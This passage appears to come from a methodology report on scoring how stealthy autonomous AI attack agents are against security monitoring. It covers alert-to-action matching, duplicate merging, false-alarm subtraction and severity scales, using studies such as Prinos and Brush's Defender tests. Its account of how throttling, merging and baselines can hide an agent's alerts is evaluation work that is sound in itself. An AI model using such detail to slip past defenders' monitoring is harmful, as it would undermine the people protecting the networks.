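The time window for matching alerts to attack actions must be wide enough to catch real matches but narrow enough to exclude background alerts. NodeZero logged about 2,388 events over 20 attacks, or roughly 15 per machine per attack. With a window of five minutes on either side of each action, 15 evenly spaced actions would cover 150 minutes. An attack lasted only one to two hours, so any background alert during it would match some action. Landauer and colleagues stress that they count alerts for each attack phase by timestamp alone, so an alert counted under a phase may not have been caused by it.

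Prinos and Brush's most useful results come from two ASR rules that their defenders switched on. The rule against stealing credentials from Windows' memory fired 55 times while NodeZero attempted this 370 times, and the rule against remote command execution fired 47 times for 66 such actions. Dividing the number of firings by the number of actions gives detection rates of 15 and 71 per cent. But neither rule logged a block within 60 seconds of a matching action, and the median gaps were between eight and 24 minutes.

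Of the 55 credential-theft records, 38 came from svchost.exe, an ordinary Windows service process, and four came from Azure's management software, so most were probably false alarms. The other 13 came from system programs such as PowerShell, which attackers also use, and some of those may have been real detections. Elsewhere in the paper, however, svchost.exe and the Azure software account for all of the records, which contradicts this count. The command-execution records mostly came from NodeZero's own programs or from processes it had started, so that rule probably detected the attacker.

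Prinos and Brush suspect that hourly throttling hid more detections. But throttling can't easily explain why *no* record fell within 60 seconds, because the first record from each process should have the correct timestamp. A clock error or a lag in NodeZero's log could also have contributed.

They also checked from the attacker's side. NodeZero recorded 15 actions that the EDR had apparently prevented. Defender reported a block on the same machine within five minutes for 13 of them and none for the other two. Some of the 13 matches could be coincidences, because some runs contained hundreds of blocks, so Defender failed to report at least two of the 15.

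Evaluators should match alerts to actions by process and account first, and use machine and time only when those are missing. They should let one alert match several actions and one action match several alerts, and merge duplicates later.

Alerts that match no logged agent action should stay in the data, marked as unattributed. Many will be background. In Landauer and colleagues' networks, routine antivirus updates raised alerts about once an hour, and employees logging in to their mail raised more during the day. Other unattributed alerts may come from the evaluators' administration of the range or from agent actions missing from the log. If unattributed alerts are about as common as alerts in quiet runs, they are probably background. A much higher rate may mean that the agent's log is incomplete or the time window is too narrow.

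### Separating Defender's decisions from everyone else's

The benchmark in the Horizon3.ai study compared two language models as defenders, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's much smaller Foundation-Sec-8B. In each of four paired trials, both models started from the same baseline attack, chose Defender settings and faced further attacks, 16 in all. In six of the eight individual trials, the model ended with the same three protections, although in one of those six it set two of them to log only.

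The settings had little visible influence on the number of blocks. Defender recorded 4,758 blocks in the 16 later attacks, and the ASR rules that the models had chosen accounted for only 51 of them. AIR made the rest on its own. Throttling exaggerates the gap, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. In the fourth trial, Cisco's model switched on no protection, yet Defender recorded 926 blocks in one attack. With Claude's settings in the same trial, it recorded 42 blocks in two attacks. A ranking by total blocks would have put Cisco's model far ahead of Claude. Prinos and Brush conclude that researchers should attribute every block to a specific rule or component, and the same applies to alerts.

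AIR's behaviour also varied between runs. Two baseline attacks, on 18 and 20 May, used the same lab and Defender settings, but AIR's blocks rose from 111 to 991. Prinos and Brush regard this as a change in AIR itself. Leftover alerts could also plausibly explain the rise, since full clean-up between runs began only after these trials. But the variation continued after clean-up began, with 926 blocks in the fourth trial. AIR also acted almost entirely against the account NodeZero started from, so a different starting account might have produced quite different figures.

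These differences are large enough that one agent could have half as many alerts as another on this stack without being any stealthier. The four baseline attacks, which all used the same attacker and no added protections, produced between 1,475 and 3,479 combined attack and Defender records, and at least 95 per cent of the records in each included a detection. Part of the spread arises because NodeZero doesn't take the same route every time. The two baselines with the most AIR blocks had the fewest records, which is consistent with blocking cutting attacks short, but four runs are too few to establish that.

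### Faults and their signs

Most of these faults leave some trace outside the alert total, provided that evaluators saved the raw telemetry and the agent's log.

| Fault | Usual effect on the alert count | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or disconnected sensor | Lower, often zero | No events of any kind from that machine or tool |
| Logging switched off for one kind of event | Lower | Other events arrive, but a test action leaves none |
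| Broken or disabled rule | Lower | The test action's event is in the telemetry, but there is no alert |
| Wrong clock | Total unchanged, matches lost | One machine's alerts are early or late by a constant amount |
| State left by an earlier run | Usually lower | Open alerts or high risk scores before the attack begins; later runs nearly empty |
| Automatic blocking in a detect-only run | Lower or higher | "Attack Disruption" tags, contained machines, or block records |
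| Export too early | Lower | A second export an hour later contains more alerts from the same run |
| Ceiling on alerts per rule run | Lower | Exactly 100 alerts, or whatever the limit is, from one rule run; more matching events than alerts |
| Hourly throttling | Lower | Never more than one record per process per hour for a rule |
| Vendor update during the series | Either | The reference attack's alerts change, or new record types appear |
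| Dropped network packets | Slightly lower | The network tool's own drop counter rises |
| Gaps in the agent's log | Total unchanged, matches lost | Many more unattributed alerts than in quiet runs |

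## Merging duplicate alerts

An AI agent can set off several alerts with one action, so evaluators merge duplicates before they compare totals. The merging rule can affect the total more than the agent's behaviour does. In a constructed example below, the same attack counts as 3,000 alerts, 40 or one, depending on the rule.

### Where duplicates come from

Duplicate alerts arise when one rule fires repeatedly as an action continues, when several rules match the same action, or when several tools detect it independently. *Aggregation and Correlation of Intrusion-Detection Alerts* (Debar and Wespi, 2001) describes an IBM console that gathers alerts from different detection tools. In one example, an attacker sent a web server two requests, the first for a file listing its user groups and the second for a file listing its accounts. Two tools raised ten alerts. For the first request, Web IDS,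 which reads the server's log, raised three alerts, one of which was a general warning triggered by the other two. RealSecure, which inspects network traffic, raised one. For the second request, Web IDS raised four alerts and RealSecure raised two.

Ten is a misleading count for two requests, but the extra alerts do contain information. RealSecure used only the requests, while Web IDS also used the server's status code, which showed that the server had accepted both. Evaluators should therefore keep a list of the original alerts behind each merged one.

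### Building a merging rule

Before merging alerts, evaluators need common names for machines and services, because one tool may identify a server by its address and another by its host name. In *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*, Valeur, Vigna and colleagues (2004) first translate every alert into one format and fill in missing fields. For alerts from software on a machine, they enter that machine as both source and target. This is a reasonable default, but it makes an intruder's later steps on a server look like the server attacking itself. Merging by source then separates those steps from the break-in that led to them.

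The next step is to choose which fields must match, such as the rule, the source, the target machine and the account. Requiring more fields to match leaves more alerts after merging. Rule names differ between tools, so merging duplicates across tools requires a shared category, such as "password guessing", in place of the rule name. Valeur and colleagues merge alerts from different tools by comparing only the fields that both alerts contain, so an alert with few fields can match too easily. It is safer to list the fields that must be present and leave an alert unmerged if it lacks one.

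It makes sense to merge alerts using their own fields rather than the log of the agent's actions. False alarms from quiet runs have to go through the same merging rule as alerts from attacks, and quiet runs have no action log. Where the log exists, evaluators can use it to check how often the rule merged alerts from unrelated actions and how often it failed to merge alerts from the same action.

Evaluators then set a time window. Valeur and colleagues allow two seconds between alerts from different tools about the same action. They chose this figure by trying a window size and inspecting the results. A window this short works only if the clocks agree and evaluators compare the times of the underlying events, since SIEM alerts can arrive late.

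The merged alert also needs a severity, and the simplest choice is the highest among the originals. Adding up the originals' weights would bring the repetition back into the weighted score. In the password-guessing example from the first section, the five alerts had a total weight of 20, and merging them into one high-severity alert would reduce that to 10.

Debar and Wespi let operators give a duplicate a new severity, higher or lower than the original. If the new severity is zero, the console ignores the duplicate but still counts it. When the count reaches 10, 50, 100, 200 or 500, the console raises a new alert about the repetition and adds the original severity times that count. They point out that failed logins to ten default accounts may deserve much more than ten times the severity of one failed login, since a single failure is probably a mistake. Keeping only the highest severity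 hides the repetition, so evaluators should also record the number of repetitions.

### Three thousand failed logins

In this hypothetical case, agent A makes 3,000 failed logins from one workstation to 20 servers between 09:00 and 11:00. It cycles through the servers, so each one receives 150 attempts, one every 48 seconds. A rule raises an alert for every failed login. Agent B also works from one workstation and triggers ten different rules once each, across four servers.

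| Alerts that the evaluator merges | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 10 |
| Same rule, source and host in the same clock hour | 40 | 10 |
| Same rule and source, whole run | 1 | 10 |
| Same host within 24 hours, any rule | 20 | 4 |
| Same source, whole run, any rule | 1 | 1 |

The same two attacks compare differently depending on the merging method. B looks 300 times stealthier than A without merging, four times stealthier with hourly merging by host, and ten times less stealthy with merging by rule and source.

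Merging by rule and source treats 3,000 wrong passwords on 20 servers the same as one wrong password on one server, which seems to overstate A's stealth. The hourly count is better for comparing agents because it rises when an agent attacks more machines or continues for longer, and both give defenders more chances to notice. The total of 40 is still arbitrary, since defenders would not notice the same attack 40 times.

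The row with a 24-hour window uses a unit from Canale (2026), *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Canale groups the alerts on one entity within 24 hours into a "dossier", which is what an analyst opens, and counts attacks, alerts and dossiers separately. The number of dossiers still depends on the choice of entity. A has 20 if alerts are grouped by attacked server, but only one if they are grouped by the workstation A used.

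### Fixed and sliding windows

Clock hours are easy to compute, but they make the count depend on when the attack starts. If agent A had started at 09:30, its two hours of guessing would have fallen in three clock hours, and the count would have been 60 instead of 40.

Evaluators can avoid this by starting each window at the first alert in a group. Valeur and colleagues do so with a 120-second window when they merge alerts that have the same source and target. With their window, agent A's first three attempts on a server fall into one group, the next three into another, and so on, making 50 groups per server and 1,000 in total.

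A window can also stay open as long as new alerts keep arriving and close only after a gap. Valeur and colleagues use this kind of window for several other steps, with gaps of two to 20 minutes. With a two-minute gap, A's attempts on each server form a single group, so A's count falls from 1,000 to 20.

This kind of window can give a lower count to an agent that guesses more often. Suppose agent C makes 600 guesses over the same two hours, trying each server once every four minutes. Every guess then forms its own group, so C's count is 600, thirty times A's, although C made a fifth as many guesses. A one-hour window that starts at the first alert in each group gives both agents a count of 40, whatever time they begin. A fixed-length window that starts this way therefore seems the best default for comparing agents. It still doesn't distinguish A from C, which is another reason to record the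 repetitions.

### How much merging reduced real alert sets

Valeur and colleagues tested their system on seven data sets and measured the effect of each step separately. Merging alerts from different tools removed 28 per cent of the alerts in traffic recorded at the Defcon 9 hacking conference, where two sensors covered the traffic between any two teams. If each merger joined two alerts, about 56 per cent of the alerts belonged to a pair. Two other data sets each came from a single sensor, so this step could not remove any alerts from them. It removed only a small fraction of the alerts in the rest.

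Merging by source and target had a much larger effect on the Treasure Hunt data set, which came from a class exercise in which students broke into a simulated payroll system. It removed 99 per cent of the alerts, mainly because the students had guessed passwords by brute force and repeatedly tried to exploit programs. Course notes on *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* give the original total as 2,811,169 alerts in four hours, which would leave roughly 28,000. The same step removed far less from a data set that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 2000, because its attacks were more focused.

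So merging duplicates can shrink one agent's alert total a hundredfold and barely change another's. An evaluator who skips this step can't assume that duplicates inflate every agent's count by about the same factor.

A large reduction in alerts doesn't show that the system merged the right ones, because merging every alert into one would give the largest reduction. None of the seven data sets came with a record good enough to check each step, so Valeur and colleagues inspected the output by hand.

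Some of their steps are more useful to an analyst than for scoring stealth. They exposed two machines to the internet for ten days and used a vulnerability scanner to check whether each attack could have worked. The system marked 97.3 per cent of the 185,185 alerts on the Linux machine and 96.5 per cent of the 74,935 on the Windows machine as unsuccessful attacks. An analyst may be glad to set those alerts aside, but evaluators should keep them in the score because a failed attack can still reveal an intruder.

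Elshoush, in *Reducing the Correlation Processing Time by Using a Novel Intrusion Alert Correlation Model*, goes further and deletes any alert that the earlier steps did not join to another, reasoning that false alarms tend to be isolated. This cut the alerts in one part of the Lincoln Laboratory data from 31 to 6. Deleting isolated alerts would be a serious mistake in a stealth test, because an agent that triggered three unrelated alerts could score zero.

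### Grouping inside the products

Monitoring products also merge alerts, often before evaluators receive any data. In the network monitor Suricata, a threshold setting controls how often a rule raises alerts. Suricata's *Global-Thresholds* describes the setting as having a type, a count, a period in seconds, and what to track, such as the source, the destination or the pair. Rule authors often put thresholds in their rules, so a Suricata log may contain fewer alerts than there were matches even before evaluators merge any alerts.

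The "limit" type caps the number of alerts in each period. Suppose a Suricata rule matches each of agent A's failed logins. With a limit of one alert an hour, A triggers 40 alerts if Suricata tracks pairs of source and destination, and two if it tracks the source alone. The "threshold" type produces an alert only after the rule has matched a set number of times. With a threshold of 100 matches an hour, tracking by source gives about 30 alerts, while tracking by pair gives none because each server receives only 75 attempts an hour.

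These settings affect only the alerts. If a rule also drops packets, Suricata still drops every matching packet, so one alert in the log may represent hundreds of blocked packets.

Elastic's password-guessing rule groups repeats by the minute, and Microsoft Defender's search tool groups attack surface reduction records by the hour. Defender also collects alerts into incidents. The tools differ in what an evaluator can recover. Elastic's rule leaves the individual login events in the SIEM, so an evaluator can regroup them. Suricata never writes the alerts its thresholds hold back, so an evaluator would have to rerun the rule on saved traffic without the threshold to recover them. An evaluator can't use Defender's search results to reconstruct the repeats it left out, though separately collected Windows logs may help.

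Where possible, evaluators should switch off grouping in the products and apply one merging rule to the alerts from every tool. If a product's grouping can't be switched off, the rule's time window should be at least as long as that product's. If evaluators merged Elastic's alerts by the minute and Defender's by the hour, the same behaviour could produce up to 60 times as many alerts in Elastic as in Defender.

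### Too little merging and too much

With too little merging, an alert score mostly measures repetition. An agent that tries one failed exploit 50 times looks far noisier than an agent that breaks into 20 machines and triggers one alert on each, even though the second agent gives defenders many more places to notice it.

Too much merging hides separate stages of an attack. Valeur and colleagues illustrate their system with an invented attack on a web server. Two network tools each detect a port scan, in which the attacker looks for services to attack. A network tool and a tool that reads the web server's log then detect the break-in, and software on the server detects two attempts to gain administrator rights. A seventh alert comes from an unrelated worm. The system sets the worm alert aside and merges the other six, from all three stages of the attack, into one high-priority alert.

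Merging everything into a single alert suits an analyst, who has one case to investigate, but it gives this attacker the same stealth score as one who scanned the server and left. The unmerged count of six is too high because it depends on how many tools were monitoring and includes the attacker's second try at the last stage. Merging within each stage gives three alerts, which fits what the attacker did much better.

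The 120-second step in their system would not keep those three stages separate. It merges alerts with the same source and target even if their rules differ, so it joins the scan to the break-in if they happen close together. Evaluators can keep stages apart by also requiring the rule or the attack stage to match.

Broad merging can also hide an attack among background alerts. Suppose, in the constructed case, that a broken script on agent A's workstation fails to log in to one of the 20 servers once an hour, with or without an attack. If evaluators merge by rule and source over the whole run, the quiet run and the attack run each have one merged alert, so subtracting the quiet run leaves zero excess alerts despite 3,000 guesses. If they merge by rule, source, host and hour, the quiet run has two alerts and the attack run has 40, which leaves 38 excess alerts.

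### Reporting three counts

No single level of merging works for every purpose, so evaluators should report three counts together: raw alerts, merged alerts and incidents. In the constructed case, with incidents grouped by source, A's counts are 3,000, 40 and 1, and B's are 10, 10 and 1. Dividing raw alerts by merged alerts gives the average repetition, which is 75 for A and 1 (no repetition) for B. The incident counts show that each could appear to an analyst as a single case.

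The raw count is worth keeping even though most of the alerts are repeats, because 3,000 alerts could cause alert fatigue in a team without good grouping software. The incident count is closer to the number of cases a team would open, but it is too coarse to rank A and B.

Evaluators should also report the merging rule, including its fields, time window and treatment of severity. They should choose the rule before the first attack run, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick one that favours a particular agent. They can then repeat the calculation with half and double the window. If two agents swap places, evaluators should report the ranking as unresolved.

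## Subtracting false alarms

Even after merging, an attack run's total includes false alarms. Evaluators estimate their number from quiet runs, which have no attacker, and subtract it. The result depends on how closely the quiet runs resemble ordinary activity, and it can vary widely by chance.

### False alarms in a working network

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois. The range they give, 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, comes from the averages for two periods. NCSA's SOC received about 134,700 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and about 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022, with better-tuned rules and automatic blocking of many attackers in the later period.

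The figure of 0.01 per cent for alerts tied to true attacks covers only the later period, when 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts came from successful attacks. Applying it to both averages would wrongly suggest a steady two to thirteen such alerts a day. One break-in, through a database account with no password, caused 1,101 of the 1,114 within four hours, and the other two known attacks of that period caused the remaining 13.

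The rules worked correctly for most of the other alerts. About 27 per cent came from attacks that failed. Another 49 per cent were "benign triggers", in which a rule detected what it was written to detect but the activity had a legitimate reason. Yang and colleagues could not explain the remaining 24 per cent. Security firms working for the centre caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers, mostly while checking for one widespread software flaw in early 2022. Another 2.6 million mainly reported logging failures. Routine internal scans, partners' websites and old systems with weak encryption caused many of the rest. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

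A test range has few sources of false alarms. In particular, it lacks the false alarms that people cause, such as alerts triggered by an administrator connecting to ten servers in a row.

The missing false alarms may do little harm to the excess, because they are missing from both the quiet run and the attack run. But their absence makes the attack stand out too clearly. A rule that detects remote administration might fire all day in a company with five administrators, yet it might never fire in 50 quiet hours on an empty range, and evaluators would then take it for a near-perfect sign of an intruder.

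Much of NCSA's network is open to researchers anywhere in the world, so it attracts far more scanning than a company network behind a firewall. The data also leave out alerts from software on the machines. Evaluators can therefore use Yang and colleagues' list of causes, but they can't assume that other networks have the same rates.

### Why rare attacks make alerts unreliable

Even a very accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

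Let *I* mean that a record belongs to an intrusion and *A* that it raises an alert. The probability that an alert is genuine follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)].

Suppose the detector catches all 20 intrusion records and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 of the others. That gives 20 true alerts and about ten false ones a day, so about two thirds of the alerts are genuine. If the detector catches only 70 per cent of the intrusion records, there are 14 true alerts and the genuine share falls to 58 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters far more. If it rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of alerts are genuine even when the detector catches all 20 intrusion records.

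Axelsson thought that a security officer in that position would soon ignore every alert. He drew on studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had yet tested this in computer security.

Tests of AI agents usually reverse his base rate, because they fit a whole attack into a few hours on a small network. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) assembled eight sets of alerts and labelled each alert as true or false. They made one set by running MITRE's imitation of the group APT29 on three machines. It spanned only 19 minutes, and the attack caused 13,612 of its 13,861 alerts, or 98 per cent. In contrast, the attack on the simulated corporate network DEDALE caused only two of about 130,000 Suricata alerts. Uetz and colleagues excluded those Suricata alerts because so few true alerts would have made their results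 unstable.

The share of alerts that are genuine therefore depends as much on the test's schedule as on the detection rules, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a share measured on a cyber range will hold at a company. The number of false alarms per hour is better to subtract, because it doesn't depend on the amount of attack activity.

### Making quiet runs

Test networks have no real users, so researchers usually simulate them. In SOCBED, a program on each client machine browses the web, sends email and works with files. DEDALE extends this to 55 virtual machines and gives users roles such as manager or developer. For the APT29 test, Uetz and colleagues used the GHOSTS tool to simulate people who browse, edit files and run PowerShell commands, and an administrator who does similar work on the directory server. Attackers use PowerShell too, so the test needs harmless PowerShell activity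 that can trigger the rules that look for it.

Evaluators then add legitimate activity that resembles an attack. Canale built incident response, routine administrator sessions, nightly backups, product launches and new software into a simulated company, and labelled them so that every false alarm had a known cause. Evaluators can do much the same on a physical or virtual range with a vulnerability scanner, a backup job, a few software updates and an administrator who resets passwords and logs in to servers remotely. One service account with an expired password would also be realistic.

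These jobs need the same schedule in both kinds of run. If a backup starts at 02:00 and all attacks take place between 10:00 and 15:00, quiet hours recorded overnight will overstate the background alerts during the attacks. Landauer and colleagues used a five-hour quiet window from the day before the main attack, at roughly the same time of day. Evaluators should also leave the attack machine on but idle during quiet runs and have their own scripts collect data as usual, so that the agent is the only difference.

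Some detectors need time to learn what is normal and raise false alarms until they do. In Landauer and colleagues' networks, nearly all of AMiner's detectors raised false alarms during the first half of the first day, but very few from the second day on. An evaluator who included that first half-day in the quiet data would subtract far too much.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. Canale compared his default population with real and synthetic reference data using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which was 0.05 for his users and between 0.25 and 0.70 for the references. A few people on a real network cause a great deal of activity, and whether one of them is busy during a particular five hours can change the alert count. A range full of average users will therefore have a steadier background than a company's network.

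The right length for the quiet data is not obvious. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to observe a new rule's false positives for 30 days before letting it block anything, but few test projects can wait that long. Evaluators should at least spread the quiet hours over the whole series, before, between and after the attacks. In Prinos and Brush's lab, Defender's automatic blocks rose ninefold, which a baseline from the first morning would have missed.

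### Merging the quiet alerts

Merging alerts only in the attack run would give absurd results. Suppose a broken script raises 60 alerts an hour, which the rule merges into one. An agent that did nothing would then get an excess of −59 alerts an hour.

The length of the quiet run also matters. If the rule merges everything from one source over a whole run, the script produces one merged alert in a 50-hour quiet run, or 0.1 for every five hours. But it produces one merged alert in a five-hour attack run too, so subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.9 of an alert wrongly attributed to the attacker. Evaluators avoid this by cutting the quiet data into pieces as long as the attack run and merging alerts within each piece separately.

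Even when the rules match, subtracting merged counts is inexact. In the previous section's password-guessing case, hourly merging by host gave agent A 40 alerts and the quiet run two, for an excess of 38. The agent was active in all 40 groups, but the broken script would have produced two of them without it. This overlap makes the excess slightly too low, and the error grows with broader merging.

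### Excess alerts and their uncertainty

Let *N* be the number of merged alerts in an attack run of *T* hours, and *b* the number of alerts per hour in the quiet runs. Then

excess alerts = *N* − *bT*.

In a hypothetical example, a network raises 300 alerts in 50 quiet hours, so *b* is 6 alerts per hour. During a five-hour attack, it raises 44 alerts. At the quiet rate, 30 would be expected in that time, which leaves an excess of 14.

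That 14 is an estimate, because both counts would come out differently if the evaluators repeated the runs. The simplest model treats alerts as independent events that arrive at a constant average rate. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The attack count contributes a variance of about 44. The quiet count has a variance of about 300, but the evaluators scale it down by 5/50 before subtracting, and the variance shrinks by the square of that factor:

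variance = 44 + (5/50)² × 300 = 44 + 3 = 47.

The standard deviation is the square root of 47, or about 6.9. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of 14, from about 1 to 27. The agent may have caused almost none or most of the alerts in the run.

This interval describes the same agent's average excess over many runs. If an evaluator only wants to know how many of these 44 alerts were extra, only the background is uncertain, with a variance of 30 + 3 = 33, and the interval narrows to about 3 to 25.

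Recording more quiet hours would hardly help here, since that can only reduce the 3 in the sum. Adding attack runs helps much more. If ten runs average 44 alerts, the variance of the average excess is 44/10 + 3 = 7.4, and the interval is about 9 to 19. The quiet data then account for 40 per cent of the variance, so recording more quiet hours becomes worthwhile.

Real alerts rarely fit the Poisson model, because one scan can raise 20 alerts at once and a working day has busy and idle hours. At NCSA, Yang and colleagues found an average of 0.14 alerts per machine in a four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65. A Poisson count with that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.37. Part of the gap arises because some machines always attract more alerts than others, so the figures don't measure how much one machine's count varies over time, but they are still good reason to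 distrust the simple formula.

Evaluators can use their own quiet data to measure how much alert counts vary compared with a Poisson process. They cut the 50 hours into ten five-hour pieces, count the merged alerts in each, and divide the variance of the ten counts by their mean. A Poisson process gives a ratio of about 1. If the ratio is 3, and the attack counts scatter to the same degree, the variance of the excess triples from 47 to 141. The interval widens to about −9 to 37, which includes zero, so the run no longer shows that the agent raised any alerts.

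Ten pieces give only a rough estimate of the ratio, though. Even if the counts follow a bell curve, a measured ratio of 3 could mean a true ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 10. Merging usually lowers the ratio because it turns a burst of 20 alerts into one, which is another reason to merge before subtracting.

A negative excess needs no correction. An agent that causes no alerts should have a negative excess about half the time, and rounding those results up to zero makes quiet agents look noisier on average.

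### A baseline for each rule

The break-in at NCSA's database did not stand out in the network's total alert count, but it was obvious from the count for the compromised server. The network raised 17,839 alerts that day, including 1,101 from the attack. The daily average for the period was 24,965, so subtracting it would give the attacker a score of about −7,100. The compromised server alone had 1,100 alerts in four hours, while the average machine on the network had 0.14.

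Separate baselines for each rule work in a similar way. The constructed attack with 44 alerts might break down like this:

| Rule detects | Quiet runs, 50 hours | Expected in 5 hours | Attack run, 5 hours | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail logins | 280 | 28 | 26 | −2 |
| Requests for forbidden web pages | 20 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Known web attacks | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 300 | 30 | 44 | 14 |

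The excesses still add up to 14, and their sum is no more certain than before. But the web-attack rule produced no alerts in 50 quiet hours. If ordinary activity triggered it 0.06 times an hour, the chance of seeing no alerts in that time would be only 5 per cent, and even that rate predicts just 0.3 alerts in five hours. The agent almost certainly caused most or all of the 12 web-attack alerts. The mail rule produces nearly all of the background alerts and provides no useful information about the attack. An evaluator with only the total could not separate the two rules, or give the mail rule a lower weight for fidelity.

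The six requests for forbidden pages are harder to judge. With an expected count of two, chance alone would produce six or more about 2 per cent of the time, which looks convincing for one rule. But in a detection stack with 93 such rules, about two would pass the same test with no attacker present, so evaluators need a stricter threshold when they check many rules for signs of the agent.

The number 93 comes from a public data set that anyone can use to practise these calculations. Landauer and colleagues collected 2,655,821 alerts from 93 kinds of detector on their eight simulated company networks, with simulated employees at work for several days around each attack. The download page, *AIT Alert Data Set*, lists between 45,544 and 634,246 alerts per network. The network with the most alerts had a longer simulation than the one with the fewest (six days rather than four) and more employees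 (24 rather than ten), but the attacker also scanned it much more heavily.

Landauer and colleagues compared each detector's alerts per minute during the attack phases with its rate in the quiet window. A Wazuh rule for common web attacks averaged more than eight alerts a minute while the attacker searched for hidden web directories and raised none in any other period they examined. A Suricata rule for faulty encrypted connections fired about as often whether or not an attack was under way. Another Suricata rule, for a type of misdirected address lookup, produced only false alarms.

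Baselines don't transfer between networks, even for the same rule. One Suricata rule fires on lookups of addresses ending in ".biz". In two of the simulations, the attacker sent stolen data to such an address, and the rule fired on the theft. In a third, the company's own addresses ended in ".biz", so the rule fired on its normal traffic.

Data theft is already under way at the start of each simulation, which makes it harder to get a clean baseline. *DeepChronos* explains that the data set's designers started the theft early to contaminate the supposedly normal period and challenge tools that learn from it. In the two networks where Suricata detected the theft, any window before it stopped contains real attack alerts and the Wazuh alerts they triggered. Subtracting these as background would make the attacker look stealthier than it was. The machines also all run Ubuntu Linux, according to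 Fraunhofer FKIE's *AIT Alert Data Set*, so the rates are weak evidence about a Windows range.

Instead of subtracting the background, evaluators could use the quiet runs to write exceptions that silence the noisy rules, much as a SOC does. Canale tested this in simulation. Exceptions learned from 12 hours without attacks cut the false alarms from one set of rules from 4,310 a day to 62, while the share of attacks detected fell only from 69 to 60 per cent. But the exceptions eliminated two-thirds of the detections for types of attack that were not available during tuning. Exceptions belong in the detection stack if the test is meant to represent a company that uses them. Using them to clean up a score is risky because they remove the agent's alerts along with the false alarms.

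### Labelling each alert by its cause

Evaluators who have matched the alerts to a log of the agent's actions can directly count the alerts the agent caused. Suppose they trace 11 of the 44 alerts in the constructed attack to the agent and 30 to ordinary activity, and cannot explain the other three. The agent then caused between 11 and 14 alerts in that run. This range is much narrower than subtraction could give, because the evaluators don't have to estimate the number of false alarms, which varies by chance.

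The labels have to be correct, which takes work. Uetz and colleagues reviewed DEDALE's labels and had to correct some, even though the data set's creators had controlled the whole simulation. Labelling is harder still when a commercial EDR product doesn't report which process was responsible.

Labelling can also miss indirect effects. If an agent locks a service account by guessing its password, the nightly backup may fail and raise five alerts. These come from the backup software and match nothing in the agent's log, so an evaluator may well label them as background. Subtraction counts them because they would not have appeared in a quiet run. But subtraction can also undercount. If an agent shuts down a server that normally raises ten false alarms an hour, its excess falls by ten an hour, while its labelled count stays the same.

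Canale's simulator avoids much of this conflict. It can generate the same period twice from the same random seed, once with added activity and once without. The original events are identical in both runs, so any extra event must come from the added activity. Activity on real machines never repeats this exactly, so evaluators using a range have to accept the noise.

Both figures are therefore worth calculating when the logs allow it. If labelling gives 12 alerts and subtraction gives 14 with an interval of 1 to 27, the two figures agree as well as anyone could expect. If labelling gives 12 and subtraction gives 60 with an interval of similar width, the agent's log is incomplete, the agent triggered alerts indirectly, or the quiet runs left out something that was happening during the attack.

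## Weighting alerts by severity and fidelity

An excess of 14 alerts could come from 14 mistyped passwords or 14 attempts to copy a company's account database. Weights let evaluators count an attempt to copy the database more heavily than a mistyped password. Monitoring products already grade alerts by severity, but evaluators can't tell from those grades how much more a serious alert should count.

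### Four severity scales

Sigma is an open format for detection rules that many monitoring products can use. Its severity levels are informational, low, medium, high and critical. According to sigma_rust's *rule.rs*, part of a code library that implements version 2.0.0 of the format, informational rules shouldn't raise alerts, because rule writers expect them to match a huge number of events. Low alerts are rarely incidents, and reviewing them regularly is enough. Medium alerts need more frequent review, and high alerts need prompt review. Rule writers should use "critical" only when an incident is almost certain.

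Elastic uses Sigma's severity names except "informational", but with different meanings. Analysts must investigate Elastic's medium alerts but can leave Sigma's for the next periodic review, so an evaluator who pools medium alerts from both rule sets is mixing two grades. Elastic also gives each rule a risk score from 0 to 100, with bands that end at 21 for low, 47 for medium, 73 for high and 100 for critical. An administrator can have Elastic take the severity or score from the triggering event instead of the rule, so two alerts from one rule may have different grades. Evaluators should save each alert's grade instead of looking it up from the rule afterwards.

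Wazuh's *Rules classification* lists 17 levels, from 0 to 16, which mix several properties. Level 5 covers users' mistakes, such as a wrong password, level 8 covers first-time events, such as a user's first login, and level 15 covers severe attacks with "No chances of false positives". The order is also doubtful in places, since an attack that has no effect on the system (level 6) ranks below a log line containing the word "error" (level 7). By default, Wazuh raises alerts from level 3 upwards, and level 3 includes successful logins, so an unweighted count can include a lot of ordinary work.

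Using the Wazuh level as the weight would make three wrong passwords count as much as one severe attack. If Wazuh had graded all 6,192 password guesses in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' Enterprise run at level 5, they would have counted as much as 2,064 severe attacks. Results from different versions of Wazuh may also not be comparable, because version 5 replaces the numbers with Sigma's five labels, according to Wazuh's *Rules*.

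According to Suricata's *Meta Keywords*, rule priorities run in the opposite direction, from 1 (the highest) to 255, though rule writers mostly use 1 to 4. A rule normally gets its priority from its class. "Web Application Attack" has priority 1 and "Not Suspicious Traffic" has priority 3, so an evaluator who used these numbers as weights would count an alert for harmless traffic three times as heavily as one for an attack.

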